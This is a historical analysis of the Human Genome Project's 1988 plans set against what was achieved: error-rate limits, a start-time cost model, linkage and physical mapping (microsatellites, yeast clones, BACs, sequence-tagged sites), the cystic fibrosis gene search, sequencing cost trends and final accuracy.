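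Leaving this open was reasonable because nobody knew which methods would succeed, but a condition without a number is hard to test. People can disagree about whether the technology is ready without either side being plainly wrong. In the project's five-year plan two years later, the U.S. Department of Energy (1990) updated the 1988 proposals and explained that better technology in almost every area now allowed more specific goals.

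The committee set the maximum acceptable error rate for the first version of the sequence at about one wrong nucleotide in 1,000, which most careful workers could achieve. A few laboratories managed one error in 5,000, but only by checking almost every nucleotide, and the committee doubted that a large operation could sustain that level of checking.

One error in 1,000 nucleotides means 3 million errors in the whole genome, and an error in about one of every five coding segments, which average about 200 nucleotides. Most sequencing errors add or drop a nucleotide. Because cells read the coding part in threes, one extra or missing nucleotide shifts every group after it. Someone searching the sequence might then fail to recognise the segment as part of a gene.

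The committee considered this tolerable for two reasons. Most errors would fall outside coding segments, and biologists interested in a particular gene would eventually correct the ones inside. The committee also believed that the two copies of the genome in one person differed at about 1 per cent of positions, or 30 million, so natural variation would far outnumber the errors. The second reason is weak because Cook-Deegan's figure for the differences between two people, very roughly 3 million, is a tenth as large. If it is right, a sequence that just met the limit would contain about as many errors as there are real differences between two people, and anyone comparing a patient's DNA with it would need further work to tell them apart.

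The committee suggested enforcing the limit by having an independent unit re-sequence a small sample of what each laboratory submitted. Ideally, the check would use a different method from the original. For example, the finished sequence shows where each restriction enzyme should cut, so a checker can cut the DNA and see whether the fragments are the right sizes.

### When to start: an illustration

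The committee did not calculate how much delay would have saved, but its figures are enough for a rough, illustrative model. Suppose that 1,200 people do nothing but sequence human DNA, each starting at the best 1987 rate of 100,000 nucleotides a year, for an initial total of 120 million a year. Suppose also that methods improve smoothly, by a factor of five every five years, whether or not the 1,200 are at work, and that the workers adopt each improvement as it arrives.

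If *t* is the number of years from now, the group's speed is 120 million × 5^(*t*/5) nucleotides a year. If it starts in year *a* and finishes in year *T*, its total output over that time must equal the genome:

∫ₐᵀ 120 million × 5^(*t*/5) d*t* = 3 billion

Dividing both sides by 120 million leaves 25 on the right, the number of years the job would take at constant speed. The integral of 5^(*t*/5) is 5^(*t*/5) divided by *k*, where *k* = (ln 5)/5, or about 0.322. So

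5^(*T*/5) = 5^(*a*/5) + 25*k* = 5^(*a*/5) + 8.05

If work starts immediately, *a* is 0 and the right-hand side is 9.05, so *T* = 5 × ln 9.05 / ln 5, or 6.8 years. If work starts in year 5, the right-hand side is 13.05 and *T* is 8.0. The number of person-years is 1,200 times the number of years from start to finish.

| Start | Finish | Person-years | Cost at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Year 6.8 | 8,200 | $820 million |
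| Year 2 | Year 7.1 | 6,200 | $620 million |
| Year 5 | Year 8.0 | 3,600 | $360 million |
| Year 10 | Year 10.9 | 1,000 | $100 million |

Starting five years later delays the finish by only a little over a year and saves more than half the labour, because the early work is so slow. With an immediate start, the first full year yields under 5 per cent of the genome and the last full year about 31 per cent.

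In this model, waiting to start saves money but never makes the project finish sooner. Whether to wait depends on how much people would pay to have the sequence earlier. The best time to start is when delaying the finish by one more year would save exactly as much as having the sequence a year earlier is worth. Starting at once is best only if that year is worth about $970 million or more. Starting in year 5 is best if it is worth about $190 million, which is close to the project's annual budget. Waiting until year 10 is best only if it is worth much less than that.

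The result changes if the workers must finish with the methods they start with, either because the machines are expensive or because results from different methods do not fit together. An immediate start then takes 25 years. A start in year 5 takes five years and finishes in year 10. Starting about six and a half years in gives the earliest possible finish, year 9.6. In this case, waiting is faster as well as cheaper. DNA sequencing is closer to the case where workers can upgrade, because a stretch read correctly with an old method does not need to be read again when a better one arrives.

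The effect of delay also depends on how fast methods improve. If speed doubles only every five years, an immediate start takes 10.8 years and 13,000 person-years, while a start in year 5 finishes in year 12.3 and takes 8,700 person-years. Delay still saves labour, but a smaller share. If methods do not improve, a five-year delay moves the finish from year 25 to year 30.

The model leaves out a lot, including the work of preparing the clones. The committee warned that isolating the last 10 to 15 per cent of them, to fill the gaps, might cost as much as isolating all the others. The model's most doubtful assumption is that methods keep improving on their own while everybody waits.

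### Why waiting alone would fail

Suppose instead that methods improve only while people are using them on a large scale. Then a group that waits five years still starts with the methods of 1987. It needs the same 8,200 person-years as a group that starts immediately, and it finishes five years later, in year 11.8.

In the experience of the National Research Council committee, the practical problems of a new mapping method became clear only when somebody tried to produce a map with it. Many approaches that looked ideal in theory failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and the committee thought the daily pressure of such problems led people to invent useful technology. It therefore recommended paying for actual mapping on a substantial scale, even though it expected most laboratories to concentrate on technique at first.

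The committee made the same argument for the sequencing pilots. It thought that only fairly large attempts at sequencing could show whether repeated sequences would make it impossible to join the readings correctly, whether there were stretches of human DNA that no microbe would copy, and whether people could reliably pick out new genes in a long sequence.

Pilots were also cheap. At 1987 prices, sequencing a million nucleotides cost $1 million to $2 million, while bulk sequencing of the human genome would cost 3,000 times as much. In the illustration, suppose that 100 people running pilots were enough to keep methods improving at the assumed rate. Over five years they would add 500 person-years, bringing the total for a start in year 5 to about 4,100 person-years, still half the total for an immediate start.

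Pilots could also show which improvements were worth funding. The committee pointed out that making one step of sequencing more efficient rarely speeds up the whole process by the same amount. If preparing the DNA takes half of a laboratory's time, even a machine that reads gels instantly can only double its output. In 1987 laboratories spent most of their time obtaining clones and breaking them into smaller ones (subcloning). Nobody had automated this work, while several of the best-known projects were building machines to read gels. The committee believed subcloning was the bottleneck at the time, but it expected that only running larger projects would reveal which steps limited them.

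## The maps: what was planned and what was built

The committee expected the linkage map to be the easier of the two, and it was, but neither map came out as planned. Geneticists made the linkage map with a different kind of marker, and laboratories had to replace most of the clones in the first physical maps before they could sequence the genome.

### The linkage map

The National Research Council committee wanted a five-year, $40 million linkage map with a few thousand restriction-fragment markers, 1 centimorgan apart. A geneticist studying a disease would first test affected families with perhaps 5 per cent of the markers, evenly spread. If the full map had 3,000 markers, that would be 150 markers, 20 centimorgans apart, so no gene would be more than about 10 centimorgans from the nearest one. When a marker seemed to be inherited with the disease, the geneticist would test the closely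 spaced markers around it. In 1988 geneticists had to start with more or less random markers and then make new ones near the gene, which took far longer.

A serious weakness of restriction-fragment markers was that most had only two forms, because the enzyme either cuts at a given spot or does not. A parent is informative for a marker only if his or her two chromosomes carry different forms of it. Even when the two forms are equally common, only half of all people carry both. To measure the distance between two such markers, a geneticist needs parents who are informative for both, and at most a quarter of parents are.

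The committee knew of a better kind of marker, a short DNA sequence repeated end to end. The number of repeats varies so much between people that one marker can have a dozen forms. With ten equally common forms, 90 per cent of people carry two different ones. The repeats known in 1988 were too few and too unevenly spread to map the whole genome. In 1989, however, several groups showed that much shorter repeats called microsatellites, such as CACACA, vary in the same way and occur all over the genome.

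Microsatellites were also easier to share. A laboratory detects one with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times, starting from two short synthetic pieces that match its ends. Anyone who knows the sequences of those pieces can have them made. To use a restriction-fragment marker, a laboratory needed a sample of cloned DNA from whoever had found the marker.

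The government's planners did not foresee how much this would help. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the five-year plan of NIH and the Department of Energy, kept the committee's 1-centimorgan map as a long-term aim but asked only for markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart by 1995. That would take 600 to 1,500 markers instead of 3,000.

By 1991 some people doubted that the project would ever produce a map with markers 1 centimorgan apart. In *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, who helped to run the programme at NIH, write that the agency started a stopgap project to make coarse maps, one chromosome at a time, with markers 10 to 15 centimorgans apart. They say that microsatellite maps of the whole genome soon overtook it, and that most geneticists, including those with NIH grants, gave up restriction-fragment markers.

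The most important of these maps came from Généthon, a laboratory near Paris. Its first, in 1992, had 814 microsatellites and covered about 90 per cent of the genome. The 1994 version had 2,066, according to Genoscope, the French national sequencing centre. That September, Généthon and several American and French groups published a combined map of 5,840 markers, including 3,617 microsatellites and 427 genes. NHGRI, the NIH genome institute, announced in *First Human Genome Project Mapping Goal Is Met* (1994) that the project had reached its target a year early.

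That target was the easier one from 1990. Whether the map also met the 1988 target depends on what counts as resolution. In *A comprehensive human linkage map with centimorgan density*, Murray, Buetow and colleagues (1994) reported an average of one marker every 0.7 centimorgans across 4,000 centimorgans. But they could place only 970 of the 5,840 markers in a unique order, or one every 4.1 centimorgans. They knew roughly where the others belonged, but not always which of two neighbours came first.

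Généthon's last map, in 1996, was better ordered. According to Genoscope, its 5,264 microsatellites occupied 2,335 separate positions, an average of 1.6 centimorgans apart, and only 1 per cent of the map's length lay in gaps of more than 10 centimorgans. The map had more markers than the committee had asked for, but its resolution still fell slightly short of the committee's target.

More markers alone could not have closed the gap. Two markers can be put in order only if some child inherits a crossover between them, and Généthon had typed its markers in only eight large families from the Paris collection of 40. Suppose that those eight families provide 150 informative sperm and egg cells. Two markers half a centimorgan apart have a 0.5 per cent chance of separating in each cell, so the chance that they never separate is 0.995¹⁵⁰, or 47 per cent. In that case they share a position on the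 map, however good the markers are. The committee had warned that a 1-centimorgan map would need more than 40 families.

This mattered little for finding disease genes. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson estimated a better than 99 per cent chance of tracing a gene to a region smaller than 0.2 per cent of the genome, or about 6 million nucleotides. The committee was also about right on timing, since the combined map appeared six years after the 1988 report and four years after the project's official start. The committee's cost estimate is harder to check, because a French muscular dystrophy charity paid for much of Généthon's work with telethon money.

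### The cystic fibrosis gene

Geneticists used partial linkage maps long before the full one was ready. Their best-known success was finding the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, when most markers were still of the old kind and nobody was sequencing human DNA in bulk.

Cystic fibrosis fills the lungs with thick mucus, and in the 1980s it usually killed patients by early adulthood. Children develop it only if they inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. Nobody knew which protein was defective, so researchers had to find the gene by its position on the chromosomes instead of working back from the protein.

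In 1985 Lap-Chee Tsui's group at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, working with the company Collaborative Research, found a marker that tended to be inherited with cystic fibrosis and was about 15 centimorgans from the gene. To find out which chromosome the marker was on, researchers used hybrid cells made by fusing human and rodent cells. These lose most of their human chromosomes as they grow, and different cell lines keep different ones. The marker showed up in the lines that had kept chromosome 7.

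Within weeks, groups in Utah and London reported much closer markers. Family studies then showed that the gene lay between two of them, in an interval of roughly 1.5 million nucleotides. Swaps in so short an interval are rare, so family studies could do little more to narrow it, though they could still rule out wrong candidates. In 1987 a London group announced a candidate gene from the interval. But in a few families a swap had separated the candidate from the disease, so it could not be the cause.

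Tsui's group tested about 250 new pieces of chromosome 7 and found two that lay inside the interval. From there it worked along the chromosome with Francis Collins's group at the University of Michigan. The usual technique was chromosome walking. A researcher uses the end of one clone to find another clone that overlaps it, then repeats this with the far end of the new clone. Each step covers a few tens of thousands of nucleotides at most, and a stretch that cannot be cloned stops the walk. Collins had helped develop a way round this, called chromosome jumping. The researcher joins the two ends of a very long fragment to form a circle, then clones only the piece around the join. That piece contains DNA from a distant point on the chromosome, where a new walk can begin. By walking and jumping, the two groups collected more than 500,000 nucleotides of DNA from the region.

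They still had to find the gene in it. They looked for pieces that matched the DNA of other animals, since evolution tends to preserve sequences that do something. One such piece also matched a cDNA, a copy of an active gene, from human sweat gland cells. This was promising because people with cystic fibrosis have unusually salty sweat. The groups assembled a cDNA of about 6,000 nucleotides and compared a patient's version with a healthy one. The patient's version lacked three nucleotides, which removed one of the protein's 1,480 amino acids. About 70 per cent of the faulty copies of the gene had this deletion, and none of the healthy copies tested had it.

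The gene covers about 250,000 nucleotides of chromosome 7, but the decisive comparison needed only the 6,000 in the cDNA, or 0.0002 per cent of the genome. This supports the committee's claim that even an incomplete map would help researchers to isolate disease genes. It gives weaker support for a dedicated genome programme, because the search began before one existed. One federal mapping effort did contribute, however. The Department of Energy's *Highlights of Research Progress* lists cystic fibrosis among the diseases whose genes researchers found with help from the department's clone collections, which two of its laboratories had been making since 1983.

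Even with a linked marker, finding a gene could take years. The Huntington's marker of 1983 was among the first that researchers tried, and many of them hoped to have the gene within a few years, but it took a decade. According to *A New Social Contract*, another chapter of Cook-Deegan's *The Gene Wars*, the gene lay in a complex and confusing region, and the paper announcing it had 58 authors from six groups. By September 1994, NHGRI counted 36 genes found from their map positions since the first success in 1986. The committee expected an ordered clone collection to save groups searching for genes the work of finding their own clones.

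### Why the size of the clones mattered

Walking yields an ordered set of clones for one small region. To cover the whole genome, laboratories planned to fingerprint a very large number of random clones and use a computer to find the overlaps. The result is a set of contigs, which Los Alamos Science's *Mapping the Genome* (1992) defines as contiguous, overlapping clones that researchers have positioned relative to one another. Ideally each chromosome would have a single contig, but in practice there are gaps, and in 1988 the mathematicians Eric Lander and Michael Waterman showed how many gaps to expect.

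Suppose a laboratory fingerprints *N* clones, each *L* nucleotides long, from a genome of *G* nucleotides. The coverage, *c* = *NL*/*G*, is the average number of clones that contain any given nucleotide. The computer can recognise an overlap only if the two clones share some minimum fraction of their length. σ is one minus that fraction, so if the minimum is 20 per cent, σ is 0.8.

Now take one clone and move along it from left to right. If another clone starts within the first 80 per cent of its length, the two share at least 20 per cent and the computer can join them. The average number of clones that start within this distance is *c*σ. If the starting points are random, the chance that none do is e^(−*c*σ), and in that case the contig ends there. Every contig has exactly one right-hand end, so

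expected number of contigs = *N* × e^(−*c*σ)

This count includes clones that overlap with nothing. With fivefold coverage and σ = 0.8, e^(−4) is about 0.018, so roughly one clone in 55 is the end of a contig. Bigger clones do not change that proportion, but far fewer of them are needed for the same coverage:

| Clone length (nucleotides) | Clones for fivefold coverage | Expected contigs | Average contig length (nucleotides) |
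|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 375,000 | 6,900 | 440,000 |
| 150,000 | 100,000 | 1,800 | 1.6 million |
| 500,000 | 30,000 | 550 | 5.5 million |
| 1 million | 15,000 | 275 | 10.9 million |

The 40,000-nucleotide clones are cosmids, the standard bacterial clones of the 1980s, and the 500,000-nucleotide ones are the yeast artificial chromosomes that Olson's laboratory introduced in 1987. To get down to 550 contigs, a laboratory would have to fingerprint about 670,000 cosmids, compared with 30,000 yeast clones. If the fingerprints are so poor that the computer can recognise only overlaps of half a clone or more, fivefold coverage with cosmids leaves about 31,000 contigs.

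The formula also explains why the first results looked discouraging. In 1990, according to the National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy, a typical contig consisted of two to six cosmids, and the agencies wanted contigs of 2 million nucleotides. The average number of clones in a contig is e^(*c*σ), which is 2.2 at onefold coverage, 5 at twofold and 55 at fivefold, so short contigs were normal for projects at an early stage. But the formula assumes every part of the genome is equally likely to end up in a clone. Since some parts hardly clone at all, real maps have more gaps than it predicts.

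### A common set of landmarks

In 1990 the government was paying for physical maps of all or part of 11 chromosomes, but the laboratories used different methods. One had fingerprinted cosmids and another had long-range maps of cutting sites, so they could not easily compare their results or merge them into one map.

In *Science* in 1989, Olson, Hood, Cantor and Botstein, all former members of the National Research Council committee, proposed solving this problem by having every laboratory describe its map in terms of sequence-tagged sites. A sequence-tagged site is a short stretch of DNA, typically 200 to 500 nucleotides, whose sequence is known and occurs only once in the genome. PCR can show within hours whether a given clone contains it. A laboratory could report the order of these sites along the chromosome whatever mapping method it had used, and any other laboratory could check the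 result.

The proposal removed the need for the expensive, permanent central store in the 1988 plan, which would have kept all the mapped clones and sent them out on request. A sequence-tagged site is a piece of text in a database, and anyone who has it can make the PCR primers, test their own clone collection and recover the DNA from that region. The idea met considerable scepticism at first, and hardly any mapping project was using it in 1990. NIH and the Department of Energy still adopted it, with a goal of one site every 100,000 nucleotides by 1995.

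That goal required sequencing about 30,000 sites of 200 to 500 nucleotides each, for a total of 6 million to 15 million nucleotides. The upper figure is as much as the main public databases held for all species in 1987. So even the physical map depended on a fair amount of sequencing, though far less than the whole genome.

A microsatellite detected by PCR can also serve as a sequence-tagged site, so thousands of markers appeared on both the linkage map and the physical map. Researchers could use these shared markers to line up the two maps directly. The committee had hoped to do this with restriction-fragment markers.

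### The yeast clone maps

Yeast clones seemed ideal for a physical map because they were large. In October 1992 a group at the Whitehead Institute published a map of most of the Y chromosome, made of 196 overlapping clones, and a French-led group published a map of the long arm of chromosome 21. CEPH, the Paris centre that supplied the family DNA, had meanwhile made a collection of yeast clones averaging nearly 1 million nucleotides. It published a first map of the whole genome in December 1993. Its 1995 version covered about 75 per cent of the genome in 225 contigs averaging about 10 million nucleotides.

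Besides fingerprinting clones, these groups tested which sequence-tagged sites each one contained. If one clone contains sites A and B, a second B and C, and a third C and D, the order must be A, B, C, D (or the reverse). The National Research Council's *Calculating the Secrets of Life* (1995) describes how Lander's laboratory at the Whitehead Institute planned to do this for all the chromosomes. The laboratory chose about 18,000 yeast clones, enough for sixfold coverage, and 9,000 sites, so that each clone would contain about three. In theory, this would put 99 per cent of the genome into about 850 contigs averaging 3.5 million nucleotides.

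The results form a table with a row for each of 18,000 clones and a column for each of 9,000 sites. Each entry is 1 if the clone contains the site and 0 if not. Because each clone is a single unbroken piece of the genome, a computer can find the order of the sites by rearranging the columns until the 1s in every row are adjacent. A fast method for this had existed since 1975, but the table has 162 million entries, and a few wrong ones are enough to make the method find no consistent order.

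About 40 to 50 per cent of the clones in the CEPH collection were chimeric, meaning that they joined DNA from two or more unrelated places in the genome. Chimeric clones can arise when two human fragments enter the same yeast cell and the cell splices them together.

Some chimeric clones are easy to spot. In the example above, a clone with A and D but neither B nor C fits no possible order, so something must be wrong. Others do more damage. If D is the last site in its contig, and a chimeric clone contains both D and a site from the end of a contig on another chromosome, the computer will join the two chromosomes and the table will show no contradiction. The usual defence was to accept a join only if at least two clones supported it, because two chimeric clones will rarely connect the same two places by chance. This rule reduces coverage, since a single good clone across a gap is no longer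 enough to close it.

Many yeast clones also lost parts of their human DNA as the yeast grew. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson call the physical map "in some ways, the most difficult and most problematic" part of the project, and recall that its progress was harder to track than that of the linkage map or the sequencing. In 1994 an international group of scientists proposed standards for reporting physical maps, partly because of doubts about the maps' quality.

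The Whitehead group worked around the problem by adding evidence that did not depend on yeast. In radiation hybrid mapping, researchers break human chromosomes with X-rays and fuse the damaged cells with hamster cells, which keep a random selection of the fragments. Two sites that are close together usually end up on the same fragment, so the cells that keep one tend to keep the other. The method uses the same principle as linkage mapping, with X-ray breaks in place of natural swaps, but it needs no families and works even for sites that are identical in everybody.

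In December 1995 the group published a map of 15,086 sequence-tagged sites. It combined tests of 10,850 sites on the yeast clones with a radiation hybrid map and Généthon's linkage map. The yeast clones covered 94 per cent of the genome and the radiation hybrids 99 per cent. The average spacing was 199,000 nucleotides, twice the target for that year. By October 1998 the project counted 52,000 sites, well over its target of 30,000.

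### Bacterial clones again

By then laboratories were phasing out yeast clones as a source of DNA for sequencing. A laboratory that sequenced a chimeric clone would publish a sequence not found in any human genome, and if a clone had lost a piece of DNA, the published sequence would lack it too. Yeast clones are also hard to separate from the yeast's own chromosomes, which are similar in size.

The replacement was the bacterial artificial chromosome, or BAC, which Melvin Simon's group at the California Institute of Technology introduced in 1992. Pieter de Jong's group at Roswell Park in Buffalo, New York, developed a close relative, the PAC. The Department of Energy gives their capacity as 90,000 to 300,000 nucleotides, several times that of a cosmid but usually well below that of a yeast clone. Each bacterium carries only one or two copies, and the human DNA is much more stable than in yeast.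 BACs and PACs also represented the genome more evenly than cosmids did. Researchers found BRCA1, the first gene known to raise the risk of breast cancer, in a BAC after other kinds of clone had failed.

By the formula, 150,000-nucleotide clones leave more than three times as many contigs as 500,000-nucleotide clones at the same coverage. Biologists accepted the extra contigs because they could trust the smaller clones, and they compensated by using more of them. From the late 1990s, a group led by Washington University fingerprinted more than 300,000 BACs, enough for roughly 15-fold coverage, and the resulting map appeared with the draft genome sequence in 2001. The group used the same kind of fingerprinting that Olson and others had used on yeast and nematodes in 1986.

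Laboratories also found ways to do without a finished map of a region. In a scheme proposed in 1996, they would sequence the two ends of every BAC in a large collection and put the end sequences in a database. After sequencing one BAC completely, a laboratory would search the database for clones whose ends matched part of it, and sequence the one that overlapped least. At 15-fold coverage with 150,000-nucleotide clones, there are 300,000 clones and 600,000 ends, or one end every 5,000 nucleotides on average, so a good next clone is usually available. The Department of Energy started two pilot projects that September. It expected small laboratories to benefit most, because they would not have to keep large clone collections or map a region in advance.

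### What the sequencers kept

The landmarks remained useful during sequencing. Sequencing groups used the sequence-tagged sites to pick out BACs from the region they wanted and to assign contigs of BACs to chromosomes. They used the linkage and radiation hybrid maps to check that the assembled sequence was in the right order. Many of the sites had first been mapped with the help of faulty yeast clones, but this didn't matter because any laboratory could test a BAC for the same site.

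Laboratories had to redo most of the early clone collections. The yeast clones were useful for finding genes and closing gaps, but most of the human sequence came from BACs and PACs, which laboratories had to put in order from scratch. Cosmids worked better in a few places. In 1995 the Department of Energy's laboratories published very detailed maps of chromosomes 16 and 19, based mainly on cosmids, and some of the chromosome 19 clones were later sequenced.

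In the late 1990s, NIH staff realised that the people whose DNA was in the bacterial clone collections had not given proper consent for its use in sequencing. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson write that NIH got interim approval for a few of the collections while laboratories recruited new donors and made new collections. During the same years, mapping fell behind sequencing. Laboratories sometimes claimed stretches of a chromosome that they were slow to finish, until NIH made rules for giving them up. Sequencing groups increasingly made their own maps as they went along, though this does not show whether they could have managed without the earlier ones.

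The committee partly anticipated this. It wrote in 1988 that cloning technology was changing and that new methods might replace all the existing ones. It also worried about the stability of clones, because researchers who put a collection of clones in order should be able to rely on it permanently. Even so, it recommended starting at full scale. This worked well for the linkage map, since geneticists could add microsatellites to the older markers and test them on the same families, but it meant paying for much of the clone ordering for the physical map twice.

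## Cheaper sequencing: the forecast and the result

The 1988 plan needed sequencing to become about 25 times cheaper within 15 years. By the end of 2002, the price of finished human sequence had fallen from between $1 and $2 a nucleotide to less than 9 cents, which is close to the forecast. But most of the technologies the committee thought promising contributed little, and most of the fall came in the last four years of that period.

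### The candidates in 1988

The National Research Council committee described several ways to speed up sequencing. It reported that experts disagreed about which would work best, and about whether the next methods would greatly increase capacity or mainly make the work less tedious.

Machines that read gels automatically were the furthest along. Groups at the California Institute of Technology, the chemical company DuPont and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg had replaced radioactive labels with fluorescent ones. In the Californian and DuPont versions, each of the four Sanger reactions got its own colour, so all four could share one lane of the gel. A laser near the bottom made each fragment glow as it passed, and a computer recorded the order of the colours, so nobody had to develop an X-ray film and read it by eye.

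The immediate aim was a commercial instrument that could read 15,000 nucleotides a day. In 1990 the National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy reported that, in the most advanced laboratories, one person with one machine could produce about 2,000 finished nucleotides a day from properly prepared DNA. Laboratories read each part of a sequence three to ten times, so producing 2,000 finished nucleotides meant reading 6,000 to 20,000. The machines had roughly reached their target within two years, and laboratories used later versions of them to sequence the human genome.

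In Japan, a consortium including Hitachi, Fuji and Seiko was planning a sequencing production line with government help. Robots would carry out the reactions, and the plant would sequence 1 million nucleotides a day at about 20 cents each, not counting the substantial cost of preparing the DNA. One prototype could sequence at most 5,000 a day, so the plant would have needed at least 200 of them. The project never became a major source of human sequence. Robots for preparing samples did become standard in large sequencing centres, which used them alongside fluorescent gel readers.

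George Church at Harvard was developing a third approach, multiplex sequencing. A laboratory attaches a different short DNA tag to each of 40 samples and processes them as one mixture. After running the gel, it transfers the fragments to a membrane and adds a radioactive probe that sticks to only one tag, which reveals the pattern for that sample. It then repeats this with a probe for the next tag. With a dozen mixtures on a gel and 250 nucleotides from each sample, one gel would yield 12 × 40 × 250 = 120,000 nucleotides. A few laboratories used the method on bacterial genomes, but fluorescent machines displaced it. Tagging and pooling samples later became routine on the machines that replaced Sanger sequencing.

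The committee also wanted serious research on physical methods such as mass spectrometry and electron microscopy. It set no targets for them and noted that hardly anyone was working on them. None of these methods produced a significant part of the first human sequence. A physical method eventually succeeded. Machines made by Oxford Nanopore, a British company, pull a strand of DNA through a tiny pore and read the sequence from changes in an electric current.

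### What changed in the laboratory

Laboratories sequenced the human genome with Sanger's method of 1977, but by 2000 they had changed nearly every step of it.

The enzymes improved first. A heat-stable enzyme lets a laboratory repeat the copying reaction many times in one tube, so it can start with much less DNA. Older enzymes also took up the altered, chain-ending nucleotides unevenly, which made some signals strong and their neighbours faint. In 1995 Stanley Tabor and Charles Richardson of Harvard Medical School showed that changing a single amino acid in the enzyme largely corrected this unevenness. With more even signals, a computer could read further along each fragment and make fewer mistakes.

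The committee had suspected that subcloning was the bottleneck. During the 1990s the large centres brought in robots that picked bacterial colonies, purified their DNA and set up the reactions in plates with 96 or 384 small wells.

Early fluorescent machines used slab gels, thin sheets that a technician poured between glass plates and loaded by hand. Samples could drift sideways as they ran, so someone had to check that the computer was following the right lane. Capillary machines later replaced the slab with a row of hair-thin tubes, which keep the samples apart and lose heat quickly, allowing a higher voltage and a faster run. The machines also refill and reload themselves, so they can work day and night with little attention. In 1990 the two agencies had listed capillaries among the "entirely new approaches" worth funding, along with mass spectrometry and X-ray imaging. According to Felsenfeld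 and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, much of the sequencing was still done on slab gels when the main effort began, but capillary machines eventually produced the vast majority of the data.

Software changed how laboratories judged their results. In 1998 Phil Green and Brent Ewing published phred, a program that gives every nucleotide in a reading a quality score. If *P* is the estimated chance that the nucleotide is wrong, the score is

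*Q* = −10 × log₁₀ *P*

A score of 20 means a 1 in 100 chance of error, and a score of 30 means 1 in 1,000. In 1987 technicians sometimes guessed at ambiguous stretches of a gel, and nobody could tell afterwards which parts they had guessed. With scores, a computer assembling the sequence could give more weight to the higher-scoring reading when two disagreed, and a laboratory could see where more work was needed.

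### The price from 1987 to 2003

Prices from different years are hard to compare because laboratories counted different things. Collins, who then ran NIH's genome centre, and Galas, who had run the Department of Energy's programme, called the measurement of cost "complex and fraught with many uncertainties" in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993). Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that NHGRI began collecting costs consistently only in 2001.

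The most important distinction is between raw and finished sequence. Raw sequence consists of several readings of each part of the genome. A laboratory produces finished sequence by assembling these readings, filling the gaps and checking the result, and each nucleotide in it counts only once.

| Date | Cost per nucleotide | Output | What the cost includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $1 to $2, finished | 7 million a year added to the main databases, all species | Salaries, supplies, overheads | National Research Council |
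| 1990 | $2 to $5, finished | About 2,000 a day per person and machine in the best laboratories | DNA preparation, salaries, overheads | National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy |
| October 1998 | About 50 cents, finished | Capacity of 90 million a year | Not itemised | The project's own count |
| September 2001 | 0.5 cents, raw | 35 billion raw in the following year, all species | Labour, materials, equipment, overheads; not clone mapping | *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* |
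| November 2002 | Under 9 cents, finished | Capacity of more than 1.4 billion a year | Not itemised | *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* for the price |
| March 2003 | 0.3 cents, raw | 42 billion raw in the previous year, all species | As for September 2001 | *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* |

The apparent rise between 1987 and 1990 is probably not real. The 1987 figure assumed a rate of work that nobody had sustained, while the 1990 range was an estimate for laboratories that sequenced routinely.

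The early forecasts were too optimistic about price. The 1990 plan set a target of 50 cents by 1995, and the agencies said they would not consider projects as large as a whole chromosome until the price had fallen that far. The 1988 report had set no such numerical condition. In 1993 Collins and Galas thought laboratories might reach 50 cents by 1996, but the price was still about that in October 1998. A planning meeting described by Oak Ridge National Laboratory had projected a capacity of 100 million nucleotides a year at 25 cents for 1998, which was nearly right about capacity but half the actual price.

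The price of sequencing fell only two- to fourfold from the 1987 range in the first eleven years, then more than fivefold in the next four. Someone checking progress in the mid-1990s could reasonably have concluded that the plan was failing.

The 9-cent figure is better understood as the price that the most efficient work had reached by the end of 2002. *Unsung Contributors*, by Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, gives it as the total cost of the human sequence per finished nucleotide. At that price, the 2.85 billion nucleotides in the finished sequence would have cost about $257 million. But NHGRI estimates that the first draft cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million, which comes to about 16 cents a nucleotide before counting the maps and the early pilot projects.

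Adjusted for inflation, the price of sequencing had fallen by late 2002 by roughly the factor of 25 that the plan called for. The unadjusted fall, from $1 or $2 to 9 cents, was 11- to 22-fold, but the planners intended the budget to rise with inflation, so the fair comparison is in constant dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 58 per cent between 1987 and 2002, so a price 25 times lower than that of 1987 would have been between 6 and 13 cents in 2002 dollars. The 9 cents of late 2002 falls inside that range, but the 16-cent average is above it. The technology therefore arrived about when the committee had hoped, but too late for most of the human sequence to benefit from the lowest price.

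Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson describe the fall to 9 cents a nucleotide as "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold, but give no starting price. A fall that large would have had to start from at least $9,000. The highest estimate from 1990 was $5, and a fall from $5 to 9 cents is only 56-fold. Costs did fall 100,000-fold between 2001 and about 2020.

### Accuracy

The finished sequence was much more accurate than the committee had asked for. The committee had accepted one error in 1,000 nucleotides for the first version. The project later adopted a limit of one in 10,000, and NHGRI puts the error rate of the finished sequence below one in 100,000.

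| | Errors in 3 billion nucleotides | Share of 200-nucleotide coding segments with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 limit | 3 million | 1 in 5 |
| Later standard | 300,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Measured rate | Under 30,000 | Fewer than 1 in 500 |

The stricter limit mattered for comparing people's genomes. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand report that a large survey in the early 2000s confirmed that any two copies of the genome differ in about 3 million places. At the measured error rate, there are at least 100 real differences for every error, compared with about one at the 1988 limit.

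Repeated reading made this possible at a falling price. If each reading has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a particular nucleotide wrong, the chance that two independent readings both get it wrong is 1 in 10,000. There are three possible wrong letters, so the chance that both readings give the same wrong one is a third of that, or 1 in 30,000.

Random readings do not cover the genome evenly, however. If each nucleotide is read six times on average, the chance that it is read exactly *n* times is 6ⁿe⁻⁶/*n*!. About 0.25 per cent of the genome is then not read at all, and another 1.5 per cent is read only once. At an error rate of 1 in 100, the nucleotides read only once would alone leave about 1.5 errors in every 10,000 nucleotides of the genome, which is already over the later limit. Laboratories used quality scores to find these weak places, so they could re-read a small part of the genome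 instead of all of it.

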